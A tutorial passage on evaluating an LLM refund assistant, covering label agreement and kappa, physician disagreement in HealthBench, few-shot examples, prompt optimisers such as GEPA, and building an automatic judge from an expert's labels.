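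For the refund shop, labelling pass or fail on one failure mode at a time is the sensible default, because the developers need to know what to repair and there are too few labellers to average their scores. The shop can add a separate label for severity, so that an unfair postage charge doesn't count the same as a refused £300 refund.

### Cohen's kappa

Suppose that labellers A and B independently judge the same 100 refund conversations:

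| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| A fails | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

They agree on 88 conversations, which sounds good. But most conversations pass, so two people would often agree even if they handed out their verdicts at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A passes 85% of conversations and B passes 87%, so by chance they would both pass 0.85 × 0.87 = 73.95% of them. They would both fail 0.15 × 0.13 = 1.95%. Chance agreement is therefore 75.9%, and

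κ = (0.88 − 0.759) / (1 − 0.759) ≈ 0.50.

In other words, A and B achieved about half of the agreement that was available beyond chance. The table shows that they both failed only eight of the 20 conversations that at least one of them failed. A labeller who passed everything without reading it would agree with A 85% of the time, but with a kappa of 0.

*Demo* (2025), which used kappa to compare three LLMs acting as labellers, gives 0.60 as a common threshold for strong agreement. Raw agreement can't substitute for kappa. In *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), two people chose the better of two answers in 50 helpfulness comparisons and agreed on 80%. Their kappa was 0.58, higher than A and B's, because chance agreement was much lower. On 50 pairs of summaries, they agreed on 60%, with a kappa of 0.21.

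When failures are very rare, a couple of disagreements can pull kappa close to zero, so it helps to include extra suspected failures in the batch used to measure agreement. Kappa is also imprecise in small samples. With 100 conversations, the 95% confidence interval around A and B's 0.50 runs from about 0.25 to 0.75, so they will learn more from the 12 conversations on which they disagreed than from kappa's second decimal place.

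### What disagreement means

A low kappa can come from careless labelling, from vague instructions or from a real difference of judgment, and the remedies differ.

Showing people the same item twice can reveal careless labelling. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two LLM answers were on a five-point scale. The researchers repeated some pairs in reverse order and included pairs of identical answers to catch anyone who wasn't reading. On repeated pairs, ratings moved by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average, and never by more than one. But different people agreed poorly about similarity of meaning. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle several labellers and ordered ratings, was 0.33 for meaning and 0.61 for form. The raters seem to have been attentive but to have had different ideas of what it means for two answers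 to say the same thing.

When two labellers disagree, discussion helps show whether the instructions were vague or the labellers' judgments differ. If they agree on a rule about headphones and then label new compatibility complaints the same way, the instructions were vague. If they understand each other's reasons and still disagree about whether a refusal sounds curt, adding to the instructions is unlikely to help.

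Many projects settle disagreements by majority vote, which works well for careless errors. If three labellers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) uses a more refined method that estimates each labeller's typical errors and takes them into account, but like majority voting, it treats the minority as mistaken.

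That assumption fails when people see things differently. Suppose that a third of customers would find a refusal curt. As the shop adds labellers, the majority verdict becomes increasingly certain to be "fine", and the data no longer shows that a third of customers would disagree. For *ClinAlign* (2026), three physicians chose the better of two medical answers. They were unanimous in 55.2% of cases and split two to one in the rest, and the team used the majority's choice as the physicians' consensus. A dataset that stores only that choice makes a narrow preference look unanimous. Keeping the individual votes takes almost no effort, and it lets the shop decide later whether one curt verdict in three is too many.

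### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), a test of how well models answer health questions, had far greater resources for labelling. The 262 physicians who worked on it have practised in 60 countries and cover 26 specialties and 49 languages, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The 5,000 conversations in the test are less varied. Liu and Liu (2025), in *Dissecting HealthBench*, found that 85% are in English and most are synthetic.

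For HealthBench, physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with a median of 11 criteria, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). Each criterion describes something an answer should or should not contain, and is worth between −10 and +10 points. An answer's score is the total points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total positive points available. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, 39% of the criteria concern completeness, 33% accuracy and 8% the quality of communication.

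Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give an example from a test of their own company's medical assistant. A clinician writes that a haemophilia patient's joint is still bleeding and that the patient's blood pressure is dropping. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the clinician in the first sentence or two to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving the dose of the clotting treatment. It deducts 10 points if the answer never says to call for emergency help. The assistant mentioned fluids but gave no dose and did not tell the clinician to call for help, so it scored 7 − 10 = −3 out of 25. Leaving out the call for help both forfeits 10 points and incurs the 10-point deduction, which may well be right in an emergency. But *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's physicians set such weights without a transparent rationale.

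HealthBench also has 34 consensus criteria, which apply to many conversations. Physicians checked model answers against them, usually with two physicians per answer and criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed the resulting 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two physicians answering at random at that rate would agree in about 65% of cases. Kappa is therefore a little under 0.4, lower than for the imaginary labellers in the refund shop example, even though the HealthBench labellers were trained doctors answering yes-or-no questions about specific criteria.

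Differences in leniency between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgments, so a few unusually strict physicians did not cause the disagreement. The choice of criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. Missing information was a better explanation. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when a question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.4% when the medical evidence itself was uncertain and 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. This supports giving labellers more context, although the type of uncertainty accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

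No physician judged the same case twice, so some of the unexplained variation may come from individual physicians being inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies with abnormal cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. They recommend keeping all the physicians' votes, because with a single "correct" label, a model whose answer matches a minority of physicians is scored the same as one that is wrong.

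In *ClinConsensus*, another medical project, two groups of physicians applied the same criteria to the same answers. They disagreed most about answers that were broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. This suggests that rubric writers should state whether an implied point counts. In the refund shop, a labeller would need to know whether "we'll sort this out for you" counts as offering a refund.

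Labellers can agree on a criterion that is wrong. Three or more physicians reviewed every example in HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor to HealthBench built on clinicians' own chats (OpenMFM, *HealthBench Professional*, 2026). *Position* (2026) compared the benchmark's clinical criteria with published medical guidelines and found support for 86% to 89% of them. The guidelines contradicted 28 of the 1,135 criteria.

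### Experts, crowd workers and what they cost

Banerjee and colleagues estimate that one crowd-sourced preference label costs $1.30, based on an earlier project that spent at least $60,000 on crowd workers. Experts cost far more, partly because their work is harder. The answers in *EuroExec* averaged about 7,500 words, and an expert needed around five hours to grade six of them, or 50 minutes each. At $30 an hour, grading one answer would cost $25. The whole project took more than 4,000 hours.

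Many recent projects hire specialists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes two from 2025. PRBench used 182 legal and financial professionals, and ProfBench used 38 experts. In 2026, *ClinAlign* used 111 physicians and *ClinConsensus* used 141. These are research projects, so they don't show how common the practice is among companies. Projects probably hire specialists because models now write fluent answers whose mistakes only a specialist would notice.

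Experts and lay people want different things. The physicians in *ClinAlign* agreed with each other more often than with the preferences that users had recorded for the same answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* reports that replacing model-written criteria with expert-written ones raised an automatic judge's accuracy by about 27% on a test called RubricBench. Neither result shows that experts label every task better. A patient, for example, may be a better judge of whether an explanation is easy to follow.

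A qualification doesn't guarantee good labels either. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians sorted 30 patient descriptions into three levels of heart risk. Their agreement with reference answers based on a formal system ranged from a kappa of 0.15 to 0.93. A company that hired one of the eight at random could have received excellent labels or nearly worthless ones. A short paid trial on cases with known answers would reveal the difference.

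Cheap labels can also waste money. Banerjee and colleagues trained models on several sets of human preferences and found that one widely used set gave much worse results than another, even after they removed duplicates and restricted the topics. The refund shop could pay outsiders to record whether a customer mentioned a fault, after checking their labels against the support lead's on 50 conversations, but judging whether an angry customer needed a human takes someone who knows the shop.

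### How labelling goes wrong

Fatigue is hard to notice in any single label. *From Passive to Proactive* (2025) tried to prevent it by showing physicians only five of the 20 turns in each medical conversation, along with the final notes. This saves a lot of reading, but the physicians don't see mistakes in the other 15 turns. Labelling fewer conversations in full is safer when an early error can spoil a later answer.

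To detect fatigue, a team can shuffle the conversations, as Li and colleagues did with their items. Failures should then be equally common at the start and end of a session. If labellers consistently fail 20% of the first 30 conversations and 10% of the last 30, they are probably missing problems late in the session. Other signs of fatigue are notes that get shorter and verdicts that change when the same conversation appears both early and late.

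In model-assisted labelling, a model proposes a label and a person accepts or changes it, which risks anchoring the person to the model's answer. In a study by Schroeder and colleagues, crowd workers largely followed the themes a model suggested. A team can measure the effect by hiding the suggestions on a random fifth of the conversations. If labellers agree with the model 95% of the time when they see its label and 80% when they don't, the suggestions are changing their verdicts. Including some deliberately wrong suggestions is a tougher test, because a labeller who accepts them is not checking.

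Agreement between labellers will not reveal anchoring, since they may all be following the same suggestion. In *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026), two experts reviewed 500 cases in which software had assigned a HealthBench criterion to a group of similar ones, and their kappa was 0.9. The task was easier than grading a medical answer. The experts were also checking existing assignments, so the kappa is weak evidence of what they would have decided without seeing the software's choices.

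Model assistance works better when people can check a suggestion against evidence. In *Position*, an LLM searched guidelines for passages that supported each criterion, and the researchers checked its results. They then lowered their estimate from 89% to 86% to allow for remaining mistakes. In the refund shop, a model could highlight the sentence in which the customer reports a fault and leave the verdict to the labeller.

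Some labellers may also secretly use a model, for instance by pasting the conversation into a chatbot, so the team pays for human judgment but gets the model's. ProfBench barred its experts from using LLMs. Its tests had shown that scores come out too high when the same model writes a rubric and applies it.

Signs that a labeller may be secretly using a model include verdicts given faster than anyone could read the conversation, unusual phrases that also appear in other people's explanations, and labels that match a particular model's more closely than other people's. Kappa can also rise, because two labellers who consult the same model will agree even when it is wrong, so a sudden improvement without new instructions is worth checking. None of this is proof, as experienced labellers can also be quick and consistent. A fairer test is to ask the labeller to talk through a few recent verdicts,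 which can be done during the discussion of disagreements.

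## Few-shot examples: putting human judgments in the prompt

The refund shop learns from labelling how often each failure occurs. During this work, the support lead also corrected some of the assistant's answers. The quickest way to use those corrections is to put a few of them in the prompt, so the model has them at the start of every new conversation.

### How a model learns from its prompt

An LLM continues the text it receives. In an example from *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a prompt lists "the sea" with "la mer" and "the window" with "la fenêtre", then ends with "cheese" and a gap. The model fills the gap with "fromage". The word "French" never appears in the prompt, but the finished pairs make a French word the most likely continuation. Researchers call this in-context learning, and call a prompt without examples "zero-shot". The examples don't change the model's weights,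 so they affect its output only while they are in the prompt.

There are competing theories of how this works. On one view, the model does something like a small training run as it reads. On another, it treats the examples as evidence about what the prompt wants. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, use the second view, which in simplified form is

P(answer | question, examples) ≈ Σₕ P(answer | question, *h*) × P(*h* | examples),

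where each *h* is one guess about the task. For the refund assistant, one guess might be "refuse everything older than 30 days" and another "refuse it unless it is faulty". An example in which a customer gets a refund for a faulty 40-day-old kettle makes the first guess much less plausible.

Examples show a model the format of an answer, the range of inputs to expect, the possible verdicts, the rule that connects inputs to verdicts, and how to judge borderline cases. Early experiments suggested that models mostly ignored the rule. In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues scrambled the labels in the examples, and accuracy on classification tasks hardly fell. But a year later, according to Qiu and colleagues, Jerry Wei and colleagues found that larger models could learn a new rule from changed labels.

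Recent models are good at learning new rules from examples in the prompt. *MatheMagic* (2025) altered the rules of mathematics and had models work out the new ones from examples. Scores were around 20% without examples, and GPT-5's rose steadily up to about 32 examples. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), GPT-6.1-Terra needed 32 examples to pass 80% on a puzzle about moving around an unfamiliar network. A newer model can therefore learn the wrong rule from a careless label that an older one would have ignored.

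Still, examples are an inefficient way to teach a rule that someone could write down. In one comparison in *MatheMagic*, stating the rule without examples beat showing 512 examples without the rule by at least 30 points. The refund shop should write out its policy and use examples only for what the policy leaves unclear.

### Three corrections in the refund prompt

Suppose the developers have repaired the search step, and the assistant now misjudges only less obvious cases. Its prompt reads:

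> You answer refund requests for an online shop. Look up the order before you answer. Customers who change their minds can return an item within 30 days. Faulty goods qualify for a refund for one year, and the shop pays the return postage.

The developers add three cases that the support lead has corrected:

> Here are three earlier cases with the right decision.
>
> Case 1: A blender bought three days ago arrived with a cracked jug. Decision: faulty. Issue the refund and send a prepaid return label, because the shop pays to return faulty goods.
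>
> Case 2: A toaster bought 50 days ago has always browned bread too slowly. Decision: unwanted. Refuse the refund politely, because the 30 days are over.
>
> Case 3: Headphones bought 60 days ago do not work with the customer's phone, which the product page lists as compatible. Decision: faulty. Issue the refund, because the product does not do what the page promised.

A full example would also include the tool calls and the wording of the reply. O'Reilly Media recommends showing tool use if the application depends on it, and says good outputs are sometimes enough without the inputs.

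A customer asks for a refund because a smart bulb bought 70 days ago won't connect to a speaker that the product page lists as compatible. With the old prompt, the assistant refused such requests because the bulb itself lit up. With Case 3 in the prompt, it recognises that a bulb that doesn't work as advertised is faulty, and issues the refund.

Another customer bought a coffee grinder 45 days ago. It took ten seconds to grind a batch when it was new and now takes a minute. Under the support lead's rule for toasters, this is a fault because the grinder has become slower. The assistant refuses the refund anyway, because the complaint sounds like the one about the slow toaster. Case 2 includes the words "from the start", but the prompt doesn't show whether the verdict would change without them. The developers could add an example of a toaster that used to brown faster, with the opposite verdict,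 or write one more sentence of instructions.

### Which examples to include

O'Reilly Media advises that examples should include each kind of input in roughly the proportion found in real traffic. For the refund shop, ten examples chosen this way would be mostly easy conversations that the assistant already handles correctly. The assistant learns more from each borderline case, but a prompt full of them gives it a misleading picture of ordinary customers.

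Qiu and colleagues measured how much unusual examples can reduce a model's accuracy. They gave models 32 sentences, mostly about films, each labelled positive or negative. Then they replaced some or all of the examples with negated sentences such as "I can't say this film is wonderful", correctly labelled as negative. With all 32 replaced, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 98.2% to 66.0%. Neutral statements such as "The sun rises in the east" reduced accuracy much less, so the negated examples did more than obscure the task. The largest Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models lost hardly any accuracy. A shop that uses a small, cheap model therefore has more reason to mix in some ordinary refund requests.

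A correct example can still make the model's answers worse, so developers need to test examples as well as check them. *From Few to Many* (2025) points out that developers can weed out harmful examples by measuring their effect on the model's performance on labelled data, but not by choosing examples similar to the question. *ClusterFewshot* (2026) groups similar candidates, samples from each group for variety, and scores each candidate by how well the model does with it as the only example. The refund shop could do the same with a dozen candidates and 50 labelled conversations, as long as it keeps those conversations out of both the prompt and the final test.

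The examples also need some balance between verdicts. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) tested five small open models on whether one sentence follows from another. When the prompt contained a single example, its label significantly affected most models' accuracy. If nine of the refund shop's ten examples end in a refund, the assistant may approve too many, so the developers should check whether wrong refunds have increased along with right ones.

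### Asking the expert about the uncertain cases

The examples most worth labelling may be the ones the model is unsure about. Researchers call this way of choosing examples active selection, and it predates LLM applications. *APE* (Qian, Sang and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that runs the same prompt on each item three times, with increasing randomness. If all three answers match, the tool skips the item. If they split two to one, a person provides the right answer and, optionally, an explanation, and the tool adds the item to the prompt as an example. The tool ranks items by entropy, the same quantity as *H*(*p*) earlier, which for three yes-or-no answers is 0 bits when they match and 0.92 bits when they split.

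For the refund assistant, this would take three model calls per conversation and save the expert from reading hundreds of routine conversations. But it misses every case in which the assistant gives the same wrong answer each time. The assistant would probably have refused the kettle refund all three times, because it had the wrong policy page each time. Error analysis on a random sample doesn't systematically miss these cases, so active selection should only supplement it.

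Qian and colleagues present no results for their tool. An older paper, *Improving Classification Performance With Human Feedback* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), shows how uneven the gains from human corrections can be, although it used the corrections to fine-tune models instead of putting them in a prompt. In each round, the researchers corrected ten wrong answers and retrained the model. On Amazon reviews, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49% with 20 labels to 71% with 100, then fell to about 64% with 150. The researchers moved the corrected items out of the test set, which raises the score slightly even if the model learns nothing.

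Past mistakes can also guide the choice of examples without appearing in the prompt. *Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success* (2025) describes a method that looks up earlier failures and finds correct examples that resemble them. It did better than the alternatives on all seven datasets, though relying on too many failures lowered accuracy on some tasks. If the assistant keeps confusing incompatible products with unwanted ones, the developers could search the support lead's correct decisions for examples involving similar products.

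### How many, in what order and with what explanation

In 2024, O'Reilly Media suggested at least five examples and saw no harm in a few dozen. In later experiments, no single number suited every task. In *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Gemini 2.0's performance on algebra levelled off at around ten examples and usually declined beyond 50. *The Few-shot Dilemma* (Tang, Tuncel and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on sorting software requirements into categories, and some got worse when the prompt contained too many relevant examples. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B's performance dropped sharply with a few examples and partly recovered with more, so a team that gave up after trying three could have stopped at the worst point.

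Some models can now read thousands of examples in one prompt. According to the survey *Efficient Task Adaptation in Large Language Models* (2026), such "many-shot" prompts can improve results further and make them less sensitive to the choice and order of examples. But the gains eventually stop. In *AdapShot* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B answered 76% of science questions correctly with 256 examples and 73% with 512, while Qwen2.5-7B did best with 256 to 512 on most tasks. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) found that performance dropped sharply beyond 900 examples. It also found that three examples in the prompt worked as well as fine-tuning the model on 5,000.

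The tests of very long prompts mostly used small models, and larger ones may handle them better. A simpler objection is that long prompts cost more. If an example takes 300 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word), 256 examples add about 77,000 tokens to each request. At 10,000 conversations a month, that is about 768 million extra tokens, or more if the assistant replies several times per conversation. Providers often charge less for text that repeats between requests, but the shop would still have to show that 256 examples work better than six.

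Order matters too, but there are too many possibilities to test them all. Qian and colleagues calculate that there are 970,200 ways to pick three examples from 100 and put them in order. The effect of position can also differ between models, so developers can't safely assume that the last example has the most influence because it is closest to the question. Qiu and colleagues replaced 28 of their 32 film examples with the unusual negated ones. Llama-2-7B scored 58.1% with these at the end and 70.1% with them at the start, while the newer Llama-3.1-8B scored 92.8% with them at the end and 85.2% with them at the start. It is safer to try a few random orders on the same labelled conversations. If the results vary by several points, a two-point gain from a new example is weak evidence that the example helps.

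Adding reasons may help more than adding examples. In *ThinkLog* (2026), a model writes log messages, the notes a program records about its own operation, and each example includes an explanation of the right answer. Increasing the number of examples from one to five made hardly any difference, but the model did well only when the explanations contained enough information. Explanations of up to 100 tokens worked about as well as the originals, which averaged 328. The support lead's critiques are about the right length and already include the rule that decided the case.

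### Retrieving and storing corrections

A fixed set of examples can't cover every product and complaint. An application can instead store all the corrections and retrieve the most similar ones for each new conversation. Stein (2024), in *How Dosu Used LangSmith to Achieve a 30% Accuracy Improvement*, describes how the start-up Dosu did this for an assistant that labels software issues. The meaning of a label depends on the customer, so training on public data would not teach the assistant which meaning to use. At one company, "enhancement" means a new feature, while at Dosu it means an improvement to an existing one.

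When a user adds a missing label or removes a wrong one, Dosu saves the corrected version with the name of the user's organisation. For each new issue, it searches that organisation's recent corrections for similar cases and puts the best matches in the prompt. Stein, who runs the company, reports that accuracy rose by more than 30% within a month of release. He does not say whether the increase is relative or in percentage points, and he gives no comparison with a fixed set of examples or better-written instructions. Dosu also had two advantages that many applications lack: each answer was a short label, and the users who corrected it wanted it to be right.

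Many of the refund shop's customers, by contrast, would "correct" any refusal, so only the support lead's corrections should go into the shop's example store automatically. Retrieval also makes the assistant more likely to copy from a case that merely looks similar. For the slow coffee grinder, a similarity search would probably rank the slow toaster first.

Some tools store these records for reuse. Langfuse (2026), for example, keeps an expert's corrected output next to the original, shows the differences and lets developers export both. The prompt usually needs only the corrected answer and the reason for it, because the original shows what the assistant should not write. The record should also include the order details and policy page that the verdict depended on, the date, and whether the team has reserved the conversation for testing. LangChain, which makes tools for LLM developers,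 similarly lets teams reuse corrections to a judge's grades in the judge's prompt.

The date matters because examples become outdated. Suppose the shop extends its return period from 30 days to 60 and updates the instructions but leaves Case 2 in the prompt. The instructions now allow a refund for a 50-day-old toaster, while Case 2 shows one being refused. The model may follow either. Before changing a policy, the developers should search the stored examples for every case that relied on the old version and have the support lead correct or delete it.

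### When examples make answers worse

Some of the strongest evidence against few-shot examples comes from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that examples "consistently" lowered the model's performance, and recommends describing the problem and the output format instead.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested whether bad examples were to blame. They retrieved similar problems, with high-quality solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, as examples for each question from a mathematics competition and a set of hard science problems. Accuracy fell in all five models. One example lowered it by roughly 6% to 16% on the mathematics questions, and three lowered it by up to 35%. The models tended to copy steps from problems that looked similar. In one case, the example and the question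 both used the digits 1 to 8, and the model reused a way of splitting the digits that did not fit the question.

Wang and colleagues then had the model compare the two problems, write down which technique carried over, and solve the new problem without seeing the example's solution. This raised GPT-4.1's score on the competition from 34% without examples to 48%. The model made better use of the useful information in the examples when it was written as general advice.

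Examples can also lower the scores of ordinary models. Twelve open models in *TEMPER* (2026) averaged 80.9% on school mathematics without examples and 74.9% with eight. In *Absurd World* (2026), examples lowered DeepSeek-R1-0528's score from 100% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the rules of the puzzle. They lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's score from 89% to 67% on one set of rules. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) concludes that for strong models, worked mathematics examples mainly help put the answer in the expected format. That can still raise a test score, because grading software may mark a correct answer wrong if its format is unexpected.

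On the other hand, GPT-5 is a reasoning model, and it learned the altered mathematics in *MatheMagic* from examples. Gemini 2.0 also gained from examples on algebra both with and without its reasoning module. The results of Qiu and colleagues on hard logic problems show how much depends on the model:

| Model | No examples | Eight examples | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58.3% | 75.0% | +16.7 |
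| Qwen2.5-72B | 59.3% | 75.2% | +15.9 |
| Gemma-4-4B | 61.5% | 70.2% | +8.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.3% | 71.5% | −1.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.0% | 87.1% | +5.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87.3% | 85.9% | −1.4 |

The two older models at the top gained about 16 points, while the newer ones gained less or lost a little. A plausible explanation is that examples help when they contain something the model doesn't know, and hinder it when they demonstrate a method it has already mastered. A model can't work out by reasoning how the refund shop distinguishes faulty toasters from unwanted ones, so the shop's examples should stay useful longer than worked arithmetic does. But none of these experiments involved customer support, and the 2026 test of GPT-6.1-Terra suppressed the model's reasoning. Whenever the shop switches to a new model, it should run the same labelled conversations with and without the examples.

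### Rewriting the instructions instead

A prompt optimiser is a program that uses labelled examples to search for a better prompt. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes one that works mainly by rewriting instructions. It runs the current prompt on a few training examples and collects the traces, scores and any written feedback. A language model uses these to diagnose what went wrong and propose new instructions. If the new instructions score better on the same examples, GEPA tests them on a larger validation set and adds the revised prompt to a pool. Each later round starts from a prompt in the pool that does best on at least one validation example, so a prompt that is good only at unusual cases can still contribute. The feedback can include human explanations, so GEPA could use the support lead's critiques directly.

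Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with MIPROv2, an optimiser that can also insert examples. These are average scores for GPT-4.1 Mini on six tasks:

| Prompt | What the optimiser changed | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | Nothing | 53.0 |
| MIPROv2 without examples | Instructions | 57.1 |
| MIPROv2 | Instructions and examples | 58.7 |
| GEPA | Instructions | 65.2 |

GEPA's prompts were also up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's, which makes each request cheaper. However, the two optimisers search in different ways, so the table doesn't prove that instructions are better than examples. In the fairer comparison, between the two versions of MIPROv2, examples added only 1.5 points on average. They raised the score by 20 points on questions that require facts from several documents, but lowered it by more than eight on a task about protecting private information.

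Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, tried GEPA on two newer reasoning models. It raised Qwen3.8-27B's score on mathematics problems from 82.8% to 90.4%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 85.2% to 90.8%. It improved neither model on questions that draw on several documents, where Agrawal and colleagues had seen large gains. With Qwen, it kept the original one-line prompt. A second optimiser, SkillOpt, raised Qwen's score from 0.62 to 0.78 on the data used to select the prompt, but Qwen did worse on new questions.

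Such disappointments are likely when an optimiser tries many prompts on a small set. If it tries *k* prompts and none is really better than the original, the best of them will still look better by roughly

(σ / √*n*) × √(2 ln *k*),

where *n* is the number of validation examples and σ is the standard deviation, across those examples, of the difference between the two prompts' scores. Suppose the refund shop tests ten rewrites on 50 conversations, and each rewrite changes the result in one conversation out of five, for better as often as for worse. Then σ is about 0.45, and the best of ten useless rewrites will appear to be about 14 percentage points better. Giummarra and colleagues treat the formula as a rough guide, and their simulations gave somewhat smaller figures. Even so, the shop should check the winning prompt on conversations the optimiser has never used.

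Optimisers can also memorise their training examples. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA expanded a five-line prompt for a computer-using agent to 195 lines, including file names and error messages from individual tasks. *p1* (2026) reports similar memorisation and finds that GEPA barely improved on the original model when the training tasks were varied reasoning problems. Irrelevant text can also reduce accuracy. As a stress test, Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to search for additions that would make a prompt worse. Trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's success on competition mathematics from 76% to 10%, because most of its responses ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer.

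Preference pairs can also be turned into written instructions. In *Towards Spec Learning*, Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026) had a model read 20 pairs and propose rules that would explain people's choices. Their software tested the rules on other pairs and turned the best ones into a prompt. A judge preferred the outputs from this prompt to those of a model fine-tuned on about 1,000 pairs 69% of the time, on average across seven datasets. Using 50 pairs instead of 20 brought no reliable improvement. The method was weakest on general helpfulness, where people's preferences don't reduce to a few rules. The winner there depended on the judge, with one preferring the written prompt 29% of the time and another 58%.

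Developers can use both instructions and examples. *promptolution* (2025), a toolkit that includes several optimisers, can add examples after the instructions are finished, because even simply chosen examples can help substantially. Whichever method the refund shop uses, the support lead should read the final prompt. An optimiser given only the headphones case might write "refund any accessory that does not work with the customer's phone". That instruction would score perfectly on the training examples, but the support lead would immediately notice that it leaves out the product page.

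## Building an automatic judge from an expert's labels

Somebody has to keep checking the assistant's answers, however good the refund prompt becomes, and the support lead can read only 400 of the month's 10,000 conversations. An automatic judge can grade all of them, but without guidance it will apply a general idea of good customer service instead of the shop's policy. The support lead's labels can supply that guidance, and further labels show how often the judge is right.

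### What to automate

Ordinary code can catch some failures without a judge. For example, when the assistant announces a refund, code can look for a matching entry in the payment record. hamel.dev recommends code wherever a fixed rule can detect the failure, because such checks take little effort and need only a few test cases. A judge needs at least 100 labelled examples and weekly maintenance, so the guide reserves judges for failures that persist after the developers fix the prompt.

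It takes judgment to decide whether the assistant has treated faulty goods as unwanted ones, so the shop builds a judge for that failure alone. According to hamel.dev, the most common mistake is to make one judge look for many kinds of error. From a single verdict on "quality", the developers couldn't tell what to repair, or which kind of error the judge and the expert disagreed about. If the assistant also keeps failing to hand conversations over to a human, that failure should get its own judge.

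### Writing the judge's prompt

The guide suggests collecting 100 to 200 expert labels for each failure mode and dividing them into three sets. The training set has 10% to 20% of the labels, which may appear as examples in the judge's prompt. Developers use the development set, another 40% to 45%, to compare the judge's verdicts with the expert's and revise the prompt. They keep the remaining 40% to 45% for a final test. With 200 labels, the split could be 30 for training, 85 for development and 85 for the test.

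Where possible, the development and test sets should each contain 30 to 50 failures and an equal number of passes. Random sampling rarely yields enough failures. If 12% of conversations fail, a random sample of 85 will contain about ten failures, so the developers have to search for more, for instance among complaints.

A short version of the refund judge's prompt might read:

> You check refund conversations for one error: treating faulty goods as unwanted ones. Customers can get a refund on faulty goods for one year and on unwanted goods for 30 days. A product that does not do what its page promised is faulty.
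>
> Fail the conversation if the customer reports a fault and the assistant applies the 30-day rule. Otherwise pass it, even if the reply is clumsy.
>
> Example: A coffee grinder bought 45 days ago has become much slower. The assistant refuses a refund because the 30 days are over. Critique: The grinder was faster when it was new, so it has developed a fault and the one-year rule applies. Verdict: Fail.
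>
> Write a critique of the conversation below, then give your verdict.

The conversation, the order details and the product page follow. The critique comes before the verdict because a model writes text in order, so the verdict can only build on reasoning that is already written. A full prompt would have several examples, including some with a passing verdict.

Husain built a judge this way for Honeycomb, whose assistant turns plain-English requests into database queries. The prompt, printed in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, describes the query language, gives some guidelines and shows three examples, each with a request, the assistant's query, a critique and a verdict. In one example, the user wanted a count per hour, and the query counted the right thing but covered only one hour. According to the critique, an hourly pattern needs at least ten hours of data, a rule that a model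 would be unlikely to guess.

To improve the judge's prompt, Husain sent Phillip Carter, Honeycomb's expert, a spreadsheet of requests and queries with the judge's critiques and verdicts. Carter added his own, and Husain revised the prompt by hand. After three rounds, Carter and the judge agreed on more than 90% of the queries. About half of the queries were bad, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed with Carter only about half the time. However, Husain was a consultant reporting on his own project, and Carter could see the judge's verdicts while giving his. Seeing them may have raised the agreement, as a model's suggestions did among Schroeder's crowd workers.

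Husain finds that most weak judge prompts have weak examples. The critiques are missing or too short, the cases are too similar, or the examples leave out information that the expert used.

### Reading the disagreements

Next, the developers run the judge on the development set and read the conversations where its verdict differs from the support lead's. Suppose the judge passes a refusal to refund some headphones because the developers didn't give it the product page, which lists the customer's phone as compatible. They should add the page. In another conversation, the assistant applies the one-year rule but offers a repair instead of a refund, and the judge fails it. The developers should add a sentence to the judge's instructions to cover this case. In a third conversation, the support lead rereads it and realises that the label was wrong.

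hamel.dev advises reading some disagreements by hand before using a prompt optimiser such as GEPA. An optimiser can rewrite the judge's instructions, but it can't notice that a label is wrong or fetch a missing product page. Given a wrong label, it may even write an instruction that reproduces the mistake.

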